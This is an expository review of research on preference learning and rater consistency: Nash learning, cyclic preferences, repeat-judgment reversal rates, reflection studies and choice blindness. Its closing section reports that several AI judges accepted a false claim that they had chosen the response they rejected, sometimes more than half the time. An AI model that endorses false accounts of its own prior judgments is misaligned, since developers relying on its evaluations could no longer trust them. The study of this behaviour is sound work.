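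The experiments with different weights also suggest that most of the improvement comes from the ranking. With the same Llama preference model, constant weights gave 40.62%, emphasising the score early gave 41.90%, and emphasising the cyclic part early gave 38.66%. The best schedule gives the cyclic part no weight in the first round and less than half its normal weight in the last.

AI models judged all these contests. Huang and colleagues found that one of the judges agreed with a human on 88% of 500 pairs. That supports the judge's general reliability, but it can't show whether the judge's preferences form the same cycles as people's.

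In Munos and colleagues' experiment on summarising posts, an AI judge preferred the best Nash-MD policy to an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. Against the same RLHF policy, pure self-play won 48.9% of the time and training against a fixed opponent won 14.8%. The researchers say they don't intend the comparison to show which approach is better, because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality. The 59.8% is also the best result from six settings of the opponent. The best Nash-MD policy beat every other policy in the experiment, so there was no need for a lottery among them.

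Bradley-Terry remains in heavy use for reward learning, as Zeng and colleagues note in their October 2026 tutorial.

### What a lottery means for users and minorities

The lottery is unbeaten only before it draws an answer. If the policy in the 80/70/60 example gives B, 80% of raters would rather have had A. Two people who ask the same question may also get different advice. Defenders can reply that language models already choose their words partly at random, and that a lottery always gives the same response when one response beats all the others. This argument works well for poems or dinner suggestions, where variety does little harm. It is less convincing for medical or legal questions, where people may reasonably expect consistent treatment and a majority of raters may not recognise the best answer. A lottery also does little for someone whose own preferences are cyclic. If the renter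 from the first section drew one of her three flats at random, she would still prefer one of the others.

Some researchers value Nash learning because it might preserve minority views. Swamy and colleagues describe two options, each the favourite of half the population. A tiny error in a reward model can make the policy always choose one option, leaving half of them dissatisfied. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of rater in nearly equal numbers, whose pooled preferences form a cycle. A slight change in those numbers makes a fully optimised reward-based policy switch from one response to another, while the Nash policy still chooses each response about a third of the time.

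But the lottery protects minorities only when there is a cycle or an exact tie. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two responses, one of which is preferred by slightly more than half of raters. Without a regularization penalty, both standard RLHF and Nash learning produce a policy that always gives the majority's response. If a few raters change their minds, the policy switches entirely to the other response.

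Cycles can produce similar jumps. If A still beats B 80% of the time and B still beats C 70% of the time, but C beats A only 50.1% of the time, the lottery gives A 40%, C 60%, and B almost nothing. If C beats A only 49.9% of the time, A beats both B and C and gets 100%. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy would smooth out the jump but move the result away from the lottery.

A response's share of the lottery can also fall when people prefer it more often. If A beat B only 70% of the time in the original cycle, the lottery would give A 40%. When that rises to 80%, A's share falls to a third, because the lottery gives more weight to C, which beats A. Kim and colleagues list this failure, which voting theorists call a violation of monotonicity, among the drawbacks of maximal lotteries; Borda counting doesn't have it.

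The set of available responses matters too, though duplicates do less damage than they do under Borda counting. If the 80/70/60 example gains an exact copy of C, the two copies can share C's half, and A and B keep their weights. Removing B has a large effect even though the lottery picks it only a sixth of the time. C beats A, the only remaining rival, so C's share rises from half to 100%.

Earlier two-player methods were hard to train because they used a second model. Self-play removes that model but doesn't guarantee steady improvement. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with a vector model built on Gemma 2B and tested it on MT-Bench, an automated test of conversation scored out of 10. The policy's score rose from 8.07 before training to 8.21 after one round, then fell to 7.70 after three. The policy trained with the hybrid model and changing weights finished at 8.24.

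### Proportional shares and Markov chains

A policy could reflect minority preferences by picking a rater at random each time and giving that rater's favourite response. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship. If 30% of raters like a response best, the policy gives it 30% of the time.

Kim and colleagues show that pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to do this. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, and nobody likes B best. If half the raters instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair still splits 50 to 50, but now nobody likes A best.

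The comparisons limit how many raters can like each response best. Raters who like A best choose it in all its comparisons, so their share can't exceed A's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues use constraints of this kind to work out which populations are possible. They then construct a policy that guarantees every group at least some fraction of its proportional share and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A further setting moves the policy towards always giving the response that beats all the others, if there is one.

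The method assumes that each rater has a complete ranking, so it suits majority cycles better than personal ones. An option's lowest win rate limits the share of raters who can rank it first. In the 80/70/60 cycle, these limits are 40% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C. They add up to only 90%, although every rater with a ranking must have a favourite. Transitive raters could not have produced those figures without error, and proportional shares have no clear meaning there.

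Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is too pessimistic, because it prepares a policy for the worst possible opponent. Their alternative starts with one response and repeatedly replaces it with another, favouring replacements that people prefer to the current one. If the current response is x, the chance of moving to y is

P(x → y) ∝ starting probability of y × exp(U(x, y))

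where U(x, y) is larger when people prefer y to x. After enough steps, the share of time spent on each response settles down, and those shares become the new policy.

If U is the log-odds and the starting policy gives all three responses equally often, the policy in the 80/70/60 example settles at about 40% A, 28% B and 32% C. Unlike the maximal lottery, this mixture is pulled towards the starting policy. It also lacks the lottery's guarantee, since A beats it 55% of the time. How much this matters depends on whether the policy should be judged against its strongest possible rival.

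When preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the chain reaches the usual RLHF policy in one step. Koriyama and Liang also prove that when the cyclic part is small, their method and Nash learning make nearly the same correction to an RLHF policy, and both make most of it by the second step. The choice between them therefore matters mainly when cycles are strong.

### When the cycle is a mistake

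A model that can represent any cycle also reproduces cycles caused by labeling mistakes. Suppose raters agree that five responses rank A, B, C, D, E, and a developer collects one label for each of the ten pairs. Nine are right, but one rater misclicks and records E as better than A. A Bradley-Terry fit with adjustable scores still puts E joint last, because E lost three of its four comparisons. A general preference model that fits all ten labels has a cycle in which A beats B, B beats E and E beats A. The maximal lottery for those labels gives A, B and E a third each, so a policy that follows it gives the worst response a third of the time.

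A real preference model learns from many prompts at once, which should soften the effect of a single wrong label. Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on simulated control tasks with some labels reversed at random. It matched a reward model on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others. Their version of self-play used each comparison directly, whereas the reward model averaged out some of the noise. They suggest that learning a preference model might narrow the gap.

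More labels per pair would help if different raters make independent slips.

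## How often do raters answer differently when asked again?

Raters rarely reverse a clear-cut judgment when asked the same question again. On contested or closely matched questions, they change their answer about a fifth to a third of the time. These estimates come from small studies of blind repeats, in which raters aren't told that they have seen an item before.

### Why most datasets can't show this

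To measure a reversal rate, a developer needs the same rater to judge the same pair twice. This seldom happens, because a repeated pair costs as much to label as a new one, and a new pair adds training data on responses the reward model hasn't seen. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same output again. Researchers can use those datasets to measure disagreement between raters, but not how often a rater changes their answer.

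In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. They could have disagreed because their standards differ, or because each would have answered differently on another day. Different standards might justify separate reward models for different groups, while inconsistency within each expert only requires more labels.

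Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add only $250 to a $5,000 project. If the true reversal rate were 20%, 500 repeats would usually measure it to within four percentage points. The 15 to 20 repeats they recommend per rater give a much less precise estimate for each person. With 20 repeats, a rater who reverses 20% of the time could easily show a rate of 5% or 35%.

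### The same kidney, ten times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to make the same moral choices repeatedly over two weeks. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the first study, which recruited 30 people, the patients differed in life gained, dependent children, past drinking and criminal record. In the second, which recruited 82, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, ability to work afterwards and obesity.

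Participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 scenarios each. Six scenarios appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the features to make the repeats harder to notice. They designed three to be easy and three to be controversial, but in the first study only one of the latter three divided people as much as intended.

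They measured how often each person picked their own more frequent choice. Someone who picks the same patient in 8 of 10 repeats is 80% stable, so 20% of their answers go against their usual choice:

| Scenarios | Answers against the person's usual choice |
|---|---|
| First study, easy | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| First study, controversial | 10.3% |
| Second study, easy | 0.4% to 1.0% |
| Second study, controversial | 12.1% to 14.2% |

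The abstract gives a range of 10% to 18% for controversial scenarios, somewhat wider than these detailed results.

These percentages are lower than reversal rates. A person who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time will, when asked twice, give conflicting answers 24% of the time, since 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24. Allowing for the large differences between people, the average reversal rate on the second study's controversial scenarios was roughly 20%. Answers from two different people would conflict 40% to 50% of the time, a little more than twice as often.

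Only five people in the second study gave perfectly consistent answers to all six repeated scenarios. On the controversial scenarios, individual stability ranged from 50%, the lowest possible score, to 100%. Someone who answered by flipping a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average.

The results cover only people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in one study and 52 in the other. More than a third of the recruits in each study gave fewer, and the researchers also discarded sessions in which someone failed an attention check. Less careful raters might change their answers more often, while doctors or patients with a stake in the decision might do so less often.

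### Difficulty matters more than haste

Haste does not seem to have caused the inconsistency. When Boerstler and colleagues kept only answers that took at least three, six or nine seconds, average stability in the second study stayed between 92% and 93%. On the controversial scenarios, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, averaging 11.4 to 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 to 10.0 seconds for the others.

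Accidental clicks also seem rare. In the second study, participants had to confirm which patient would get the kidney and could go back if they had the wrong one. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials on every repeated scenario. Some people may have confirmed without reading, but unnoticed slips should have affected the easy scenarios too, where at most 1% of answers went against the usual choice.

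The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices, which gave every patient a score based on their features. On controversial scenarios, participants' answers were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. The number of features that differed mattered less. In one easy scenario, the patients differed on all five features, yet answers were still 99% stable.

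Part of this correlation comes from the method itself. The repeated scenarios supplied about a fifth of the choices used to fit each person's scores, so giving different answers to the same scenario brings the scores of its two options closer together. Still, the Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, in which people contradict themselves mostly on pairs with close scores.

Choices within close pairs show most precisely how a person weighs one consideration against another, so developers can't just avoid those pairs. A person who is indifferent between two patients may also choose a different one when asked again, without any change in values. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients won't be indifferent to the result.

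Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people made decisions by training a separate model on each session's choices. Models trained on different sessions from the same person made the same choice for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. For a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule, the figure was about 88%. They take the gap as evidence that people changed their decision-making between sessions. However, random errors, which the simulated person never made, would lower agreement even if a person's values stayed the same. A fairer comparison would give the simulated person a realistic error rate.

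### Repeated judgments of chatbot answers

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked people to compare answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair used stored facts about the person, and the other did not. Ten people returned three days later to judge 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices:

| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again |
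|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Total | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The other 32% included switches to "about the same" as well as reversals of preference. Participants chose "about the same" 18% of the time in the main study. If they chose it equally often in the retest, only about 14% of the repeated judgments were reversals. If all 32% were reversals, error alone could make 16% of triples circular.

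Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Even if all 75 judgments were independent, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 11 points either way, and judgments from the same person are unlikely to be independent. People repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, as one would expect, but chance could easily explain the difference.

The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, where it reached 72.8% accuracy, and described this as approaching the 73.9% retest figure. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* similarly treats the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper bound on a model's accuracy. Neither figure is a ceiling, because a model doesn't have to reproduce human errors. If a rater has a fixed preference but records it wrongly 15% of the time, the rater's answers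 to the same question asked twice will match 74.5% of the time. A model that has learned the underlying preference will match 85% of the rater's answers.

Repeated judgments look much steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight raters scored how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. In each round, every rater saw three of the pairs twice, with the order of the answers swapped and at least 12 other items in between. Across the 24 repeats on each scale, no score changed by more than one point.

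Much of the contrast with the preference study comes from how the researchers counted changes. The similarity score stayed the same in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The combined rate is 74%, not far from the preference study's 68%. In the preference study, a one-step move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a disagreement, while Qiu and colleagues could describe a move of the same size as a small change in score.

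The tasks also differed. Raters in the similarity study saw the repeats within the same round, so some may have remembered their first answers, while raters in the preference study waited three days. Judging similarity is also more descriptive than choosing a preference. Qiu and colleagues defined every point on the similarity scale and gave three worked examples, whereas raters in the preference study had to decide which answer they would rather receive, which may depend on what they need that day. Neither group of researchers varied these factors separately, so it's unclear which matters most.

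### Similar prompts are not repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. PRISM contains scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains scores for how harmful prompts are. They used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

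Neither percentage measures how often raters reversed a judgment. In PRISM, the software compared the prompts but not the answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In many of the others, the rater may have thought one answer was better. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool of pairs found an inconsistency rate of 54.9%.

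The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of those pairs differed in harmfulness. In one pair, for example, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it holds about pupils. Raters scored the second 22.7 points higher on average. Reasonable distinctions like this count towards the 35.7%. In a closer analysis that allowed for expected differences, only 11.6% of the observations counted as strongly inconsistent.

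The other three pairs make essentially the same request in different words, and 16.7% of observations on them differed by more than 30 points. One person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. These differences are good evidence that wording can affect judgments, but weak evidence about whether raters would later answer the same wording differently. The equivalence of the prompts is also a single researcher's judgment, and raters as a group scored one of the reactor requests 15 points higher than the other.

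### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for exact repeats in PRISM by narrowing the inconsistent pairs to those with the same rater, prompt, answer and model. In the 44 pairs that remained, the two scores differed by 35 points on average.

They interpreted these cases using ideas from survey research. They describe Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their earlier answers. One explanation is that many people had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Constructed preferences, by contrast, rest on real considerations, but people may think of different ones when asked again.

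| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

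These percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are among raters, because the researchers chose the 44 cases for their differing scores and left out every repeat with similar scores.

They also inferred the categories mainly from the content, without asking the raters what they were thinking. They classed all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or task-based ones. That split partly reflects their assumption that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting. The person who scored the reply to "Hello" at 10 and 100 may have had no opinion, or may have used the scale carelessly.

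The categories still matter for training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a reward model can reasonably learn a weak preference for A. If the rater has no opinion (a non-attitude), there is no preference to learn. Purely random choices would do limited harm because they pull the two answers' scores together, which is appropriate if nobody prefers either one. Raters without an opinion do more harm if they habitually choose the first or longest answer, for example, because the reward model may learn that habit as a preference.

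### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. Here they measure inconsistency without repeated items, by comparing the variance of each rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the variance expected from random groups of prompts scored by the same person. A rater who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones may therefore seem less consistent than one who scores them all alike.

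They then simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reached a different majority verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. Some of these changes may reflect close votes. Drawing panels from a random half of the raters would show how many changes to expect without any difference in consistency.

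The more consistent half also gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that gap, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full gap as the shift caused by filtering. They argue that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments. But raters in the two halves may also hold different values, in which case filtering would remove a more permissive view of harm from the training data.

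A developer would struggle to identify inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also say it is still an open question whether filtering out such raters would improve a reward model.

### What repeated answers can reveal

One contradictory answer could have several causes, but each tends to leave a different pattern over a longer series:

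| Cause | Second answer in the same session | Answers in later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Sometimes differs | Differ about as often as within a session |
| Passing mood | Usually matches | Change, then change back |
| Changed view | Usually matches | Change and stay changed |
| Constructed preference | Often matches if the wording is the same | May change with wording, order or recent experience |

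Suppose repeated answers conflict 10% of the time within a session and 20% of the time between days. Under the assumptions of Birnbaum's true-and-error model, the 10% measures error alone. Let d be the probability that the true preference changes between days. Then

0.9d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.2

so d is 12.5%. Boerstler and colleagues' second study has the right structure for such an analysis, with each repeated scenario appearing twice per session. Two sessions can't distinguish a passing mood from a lasting change of view, but ten sessions might.

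If raters remember their earlier answers, they will contradict themselves less often within a session, and the calculation will count some ordinary errors as changes of preference. A longer gap between the repeated questions reduces this problem but allows more time for real changes.

A rater can answer consistently and still judge the wrong thing. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give the same answer every time, even if the developer meant something broader. A preference constructed on the spot can also repeat perfectly if the same wording always brings the same considerations to mind. Rewording the question or swapping the order of the answers can reveal this, although a rater may also change their answer because the new wording means something different.

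When a rater's two blind answers conflict, asking again several times can show which answer the rater gives more often, but not which one they would stand by after seeing both.

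## Do people correct their judgments when they reconsider?

People often change a judgment when they learn that it conflicts with a rule they accept or a fact they had missed. These changes are the best evidence that reconsidering corrects errors. People also change their answers after thinking longer, explaining themselves or judging more examples, but researchers have rarely shown that the new answers are better. Most raters don't report the switch when an experimenter replaces their choice with the opposite one.

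### Choosing a rule, then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether 110 people, mostly undergraduates, regarded their own inconsistent choices as mistakes. They count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by it after understanding what the rule and the choice imply. The experiment had three blocks:

1. Participants read general rules for choosing between gambles and decided which ones to adopt. One rule was transitivity.
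2. They made 33 choices between particular gambles, many of which had led people to break the rules in earlier experiments.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

At the end, the researchers picked one decision at random and paid the participant according to it. If the decision was about transitivity, the participant chose between A and B and between B and C. The rule then determined the choice between A and C for participants who had adopted it, while the others made that choice themselves, so adopting a rule meant giving up some control.

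People might adopt any rule that an experimenter offers, so the researchers also included the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, a person who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Only 11% of participants adopted this rule, while 83% adopted transitivity. Of those who adopted transitivity, 43% later broke it. Across all six standard rules, people who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

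The third block shows what they did about the conflicts:

| Adopted rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
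| All six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

"Other changes" covers people who changed their choices and either still broke the rule or also dropped it.

The second row is most similar to the repeated comparisons in the previous section. When people saw that they had answered the same question in two different ways, they usually made the answers agree. But this doesn't show which of the two answers was the mistake.

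The same problem affects cycles, because reversing any one of the three choices produces a consistent ranking. Someone who re-answered all three questions by coin flip would get a consistent ranking 75% of the time. The 66% therefore shows that people were willing to give up a cycle, but it is weak evidence that they arrived at the ranking they really held. The comparison with the opposite rule is also a little unfair, since only two of the eight possible sets of answers satisfy that rule by forming a cycle, and a participant trying to obey it could easily change the wrong choice.

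Some of the 41 conflicts came from people switching sides several times on a price list, rather than from cycles among three gambles. A price list is an ordered series of choices in which a consistent person switches sides only once.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also don't separate slips from real cyclic preferences. Earlier experiments suggest that most cycles recorded in a single round are slips, which people can correct without giving up a real preference. But the renter who really prefers each flat to the last would have to overrule one of her preferences to satisfy transitivity. If she did, she and someone who corrected a slip would both appear in the table as people who changed their choices.

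### Pressure to be consistent

Participants may have changed their choices because the screen showed them a conflict and they felt they ought to remove it. The researchers tried to limit this pressure by using neutral wording and making it as easy to drop the rule as to change the choices. They also note that Slovic and Tversky (1974) found few revisions even after explaining to people which principle their choices had broken, so an experimenter's explanation doesn't always persuade people to conform.

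A later online version with 500 people gives more reason for doubt. It tested a rule called independence, which says that a preference between two gambles should stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble. When participants' choices conflicted with this rule after they had adopted it, they changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. Participants seem to have followed whichever rule they had adopted, sensible or not. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute some of this to online participants paying less attention. They didn't repeat the test for transitivity online.

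The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the rule in 30%. If people changed their choices mainly because of insight from careful thought, we would expect the high scorers to have done so more often than the low scorers.

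The experiment had no placebo in which people reconsidered choices that already fit the rule, so it's hard to know how many choices would have changed simply because people got a second look. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out the placebo to avoid tiring participants, and tiredness seems to have affected the results. In a version that charged people $1 for making their own choice instead of using a rule, they left 33% of conflicts unrevised at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Some people may therefore have left conflicts unrevised only because they had stopped trying.

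*The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* used the same method but varied how clearly participants could see which outcomes of two gambles would occur together. People adopted the rules significantly less often than in the original experiment. Those who broke a rule were also more likely to keep their choices and drop the rule. So the high rate of correction in the original experiment depended at least partly on which choices people were given and how the researchers presented them.

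### Second thoughts after using the advice

People who act on a chatbot's advice can find out whether it was good. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to record how users' opinions of a chatbot's answers change. After a conversation on a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE asks the user to rate the answer on several five-point scales. If the user later opens an email that seems related, BITE shows the original conversation and asks for a new rating.

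Eight people used it for two weeks. BITE recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first:

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | Above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | Above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

All five scales moved in the unfavourable direction, but the evidence is much weaker than 71 independent pairs of ratings would provide. All 29 changes in clarity were falls. If those changes were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be far below one in a million, but the reported p-value is 0.068, which is what the test would give if four people all moved in the same direction. The researchers therefore probably compared each person's average ratings, and the clarity result may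 come from only half of the participants. Only trust passed the usual 5% threshold, and with five independent tests, at least one would pass by chance 23% of the time.

Ratings can also fall for ordinary reasons. Someone who first gives five out of five can only repeat that rating or lower it. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no objective measure of whether the advice worked. They acknowledge that some revisions may reflect hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out think they should have seen it coming.

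Individual cases are more informative than the averages. One participant used ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy in an email to colleagues. A colleague replied that the policy had been repealed, and the participant confirmed this elsewhere and lowered the rating. The second judgment was better because the participant had learned a relevant fact. Another participant read several papers after discussing a school project with a chatbot, then raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy. That person may also have learned something, but may just have felt more comfortable with the answer after spending more time on the subject.

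The study supports asking people for a second rating when they can check their first against what happened later. It is too small to show how often these ratings fall, or whether users in general trust chatbots too much at first.

### When raters spell out their standards

Putting a judgment into words can reveal considerations that a quick comparison misses. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, asked five computer science graduate students how an AI assistant should handle a contentious request. Each student ranked four sample answers, then described an ideal answer and the factors an assistant should consider. They then spent about 35 minutes exploring a tree of possible answers, organised by the assumptions behind them, and revised what they had written.

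Two of the five students changed their ideal answer. One had wanted the answer to a question about skin-whitening products to begin with a warning about harmful beauty standards. After exploring the tree, this student preferred to explain the history and the market, then ask what the user wanted to know. The other three kept their answers and added to them. For example, a student who would refuse to help someone cheat on an exam added an offer to help the person study.

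Comparing only the first and last versions misses some of the changes. One student considered a request to polish an essay that called colonisation a blessing for indigenous people. The student first refused, then decided that polishing it might be acceptable for a class exercise, then refused again out of worry that people would exploit this exception. The final decision matched the first, but the student now had a reason for rejecting the exception.

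Confidence rose for three students and fell for two. One of those two said that greater clarity had made them less confident, which is reasonable when a question turns out to be harder than it seemed. Confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether the students' judgments improved. Ye and colleagues chose not to grade the revisions against an outside standard. Every student did the ranking first and the longer exercise second, so extra time alone could explain some of the changes.

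The researchers saw similar revisions among five people writing philosophy essays, who first used ChatGPT and then the tree. One reversed their answer to whether being identical differs from being indistinguishable. Philosophers still dispute that question, so nobody can say whether the reversal was a correction. Three others refined their answers, and one only added open questions.

Raters can also notice a detail they had overlooked. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of a job advert and a beauty advert. The workers then marked the passages that mattered and explained how their own background had affected their view. One had called the job advert "very fair", but later pointed out that its demand for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly. She was still looking at the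 same text, so she noticed the problem through closer reading rather than new information.

Arzberger and colleagues don't count how many workers changed their views, so this example can't show how often reflection changes people's minds. The task took 32 minutes on average, and some people found it upsetting to recall discrimination or think about their own privilege. Others wrote almost nothing, which the researchers interpret as a decision to withhold effort. Longer explanations may therefore come mostly from people willing to discuss their lives with a stranger.

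### Standards that change during the work

A rater may also revise their criteria while judging. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term criteria drift for this. Nine developers graded a language model's attempts to extract names and other entities from tweets, and a tool called EvalGen used their grades to build automatic checks. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they encountered new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

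Two developers, for example, at first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model failed this test, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. They may have realised that the original rule was too strict for their purpose, or they may have lowered their expectations to suit the model. It is impossible to tell which from the grades alone.

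One of these two developers also twice gave an output a bad grade to match earlier grades, even though the output didn't seem bad. This made the grades more consistent but less accurate. Anyone who measured only the reversal rate would count it as an improvement.

A reward model trained on all the grades would treat a change in standards as noise. If a rater fails an output under the strict rule on Monday and passes a similar one under the looser rule on Friday, the training data contain a contradiction, even though the rater applied a clear rule each day. Regrading the earlier outputs under the looser rule would remove the contradiction. Raters may have to regrade repeatedly, because the researchers doubt that criteria ever settle completely when they depend on the model's outputs.

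People don't necessarily correct bad standards by judging more rounds. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated language models' answers over three rounds, taking a more analytical approach in the last. Throughout, they tended to treat dense answers and long lists of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. They also continued to misinterpret answers and to disagree with one another. They received no feedback between rounds that would have shown them they were mistaking density and long reference lists for quality.

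### Defending a choice they didn't make

Asking raters to explain their choices would be a useful check if they could reliably recognise those choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this with 50 online workers, using a technique from psychology called choice blindness. Each worker compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, and then justified some of the choices. In four cases, the justification page showed the worker's rejected response under a heading that described it as their selection.

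Workers explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so they missed or let pass the other 91%. Thirty-nine of the 50 workers never objected. One worker had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. After the swap, the worker praised the other response for being specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

That worker was not typical. Wu classified the justifications by which response they matched:

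| What the worker wrote | Swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the response they had chosen | 18 (9%) |
| Gave reasons that matched the response they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Gave reasons that matched the response they had rejected | 42 (21%) |
| Gave only general praise, such as "Good response" | 71 (35.5%) |

About a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the rejected response. More than a third still fitted the original choice, so those workers apparently remembered something about it even though they didn't report the swap. Another nine workers who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some people may have noticed and decided not to complain, perhaps because they assumed the website had made an error.

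AI models first classified these justifications, and Wu then checked the classifications by hand. Distinguishing specific reasons from general praise is partly a matter of interpretation, but explicit objections are straightforward to count.

Wu concludes that the preferences used in RLHF depend on how developers ask for them, but the experiment supports only a narrower conclusion about how workers explain their choices. The swap on the justification page doesn't alter the choice a worker has already recorded, which is the one ordinary preference collection would store. Wu didn't ask the workers to compare the same two responses again, so it is unclear whether the swap changed what they preferred. Earlier studies that Wu cites did find such changes. People's later choices between faces shifted towards the one they had been told they chose, and false feedback about people's political answers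 changed their voting intentions.

If a developer checks old labels by showing raters only the response labeled as preferred, the raters may defend it whether or not the label is right. Showing both responses and hiding the earlier choice would avoid this problem, but raters would then be judging the pair again without reconsidering their earlier choice.

### AI judges under pressure

Wu put fifteen AI judges in a similar position. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu calmly thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time.

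The models had an advantage over the human workers because their original answers and explanations were still in the conversation. When Wu had them give their original label without an explanation, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected the statement almost every time, so some could apparently work from the label or reread the responses.

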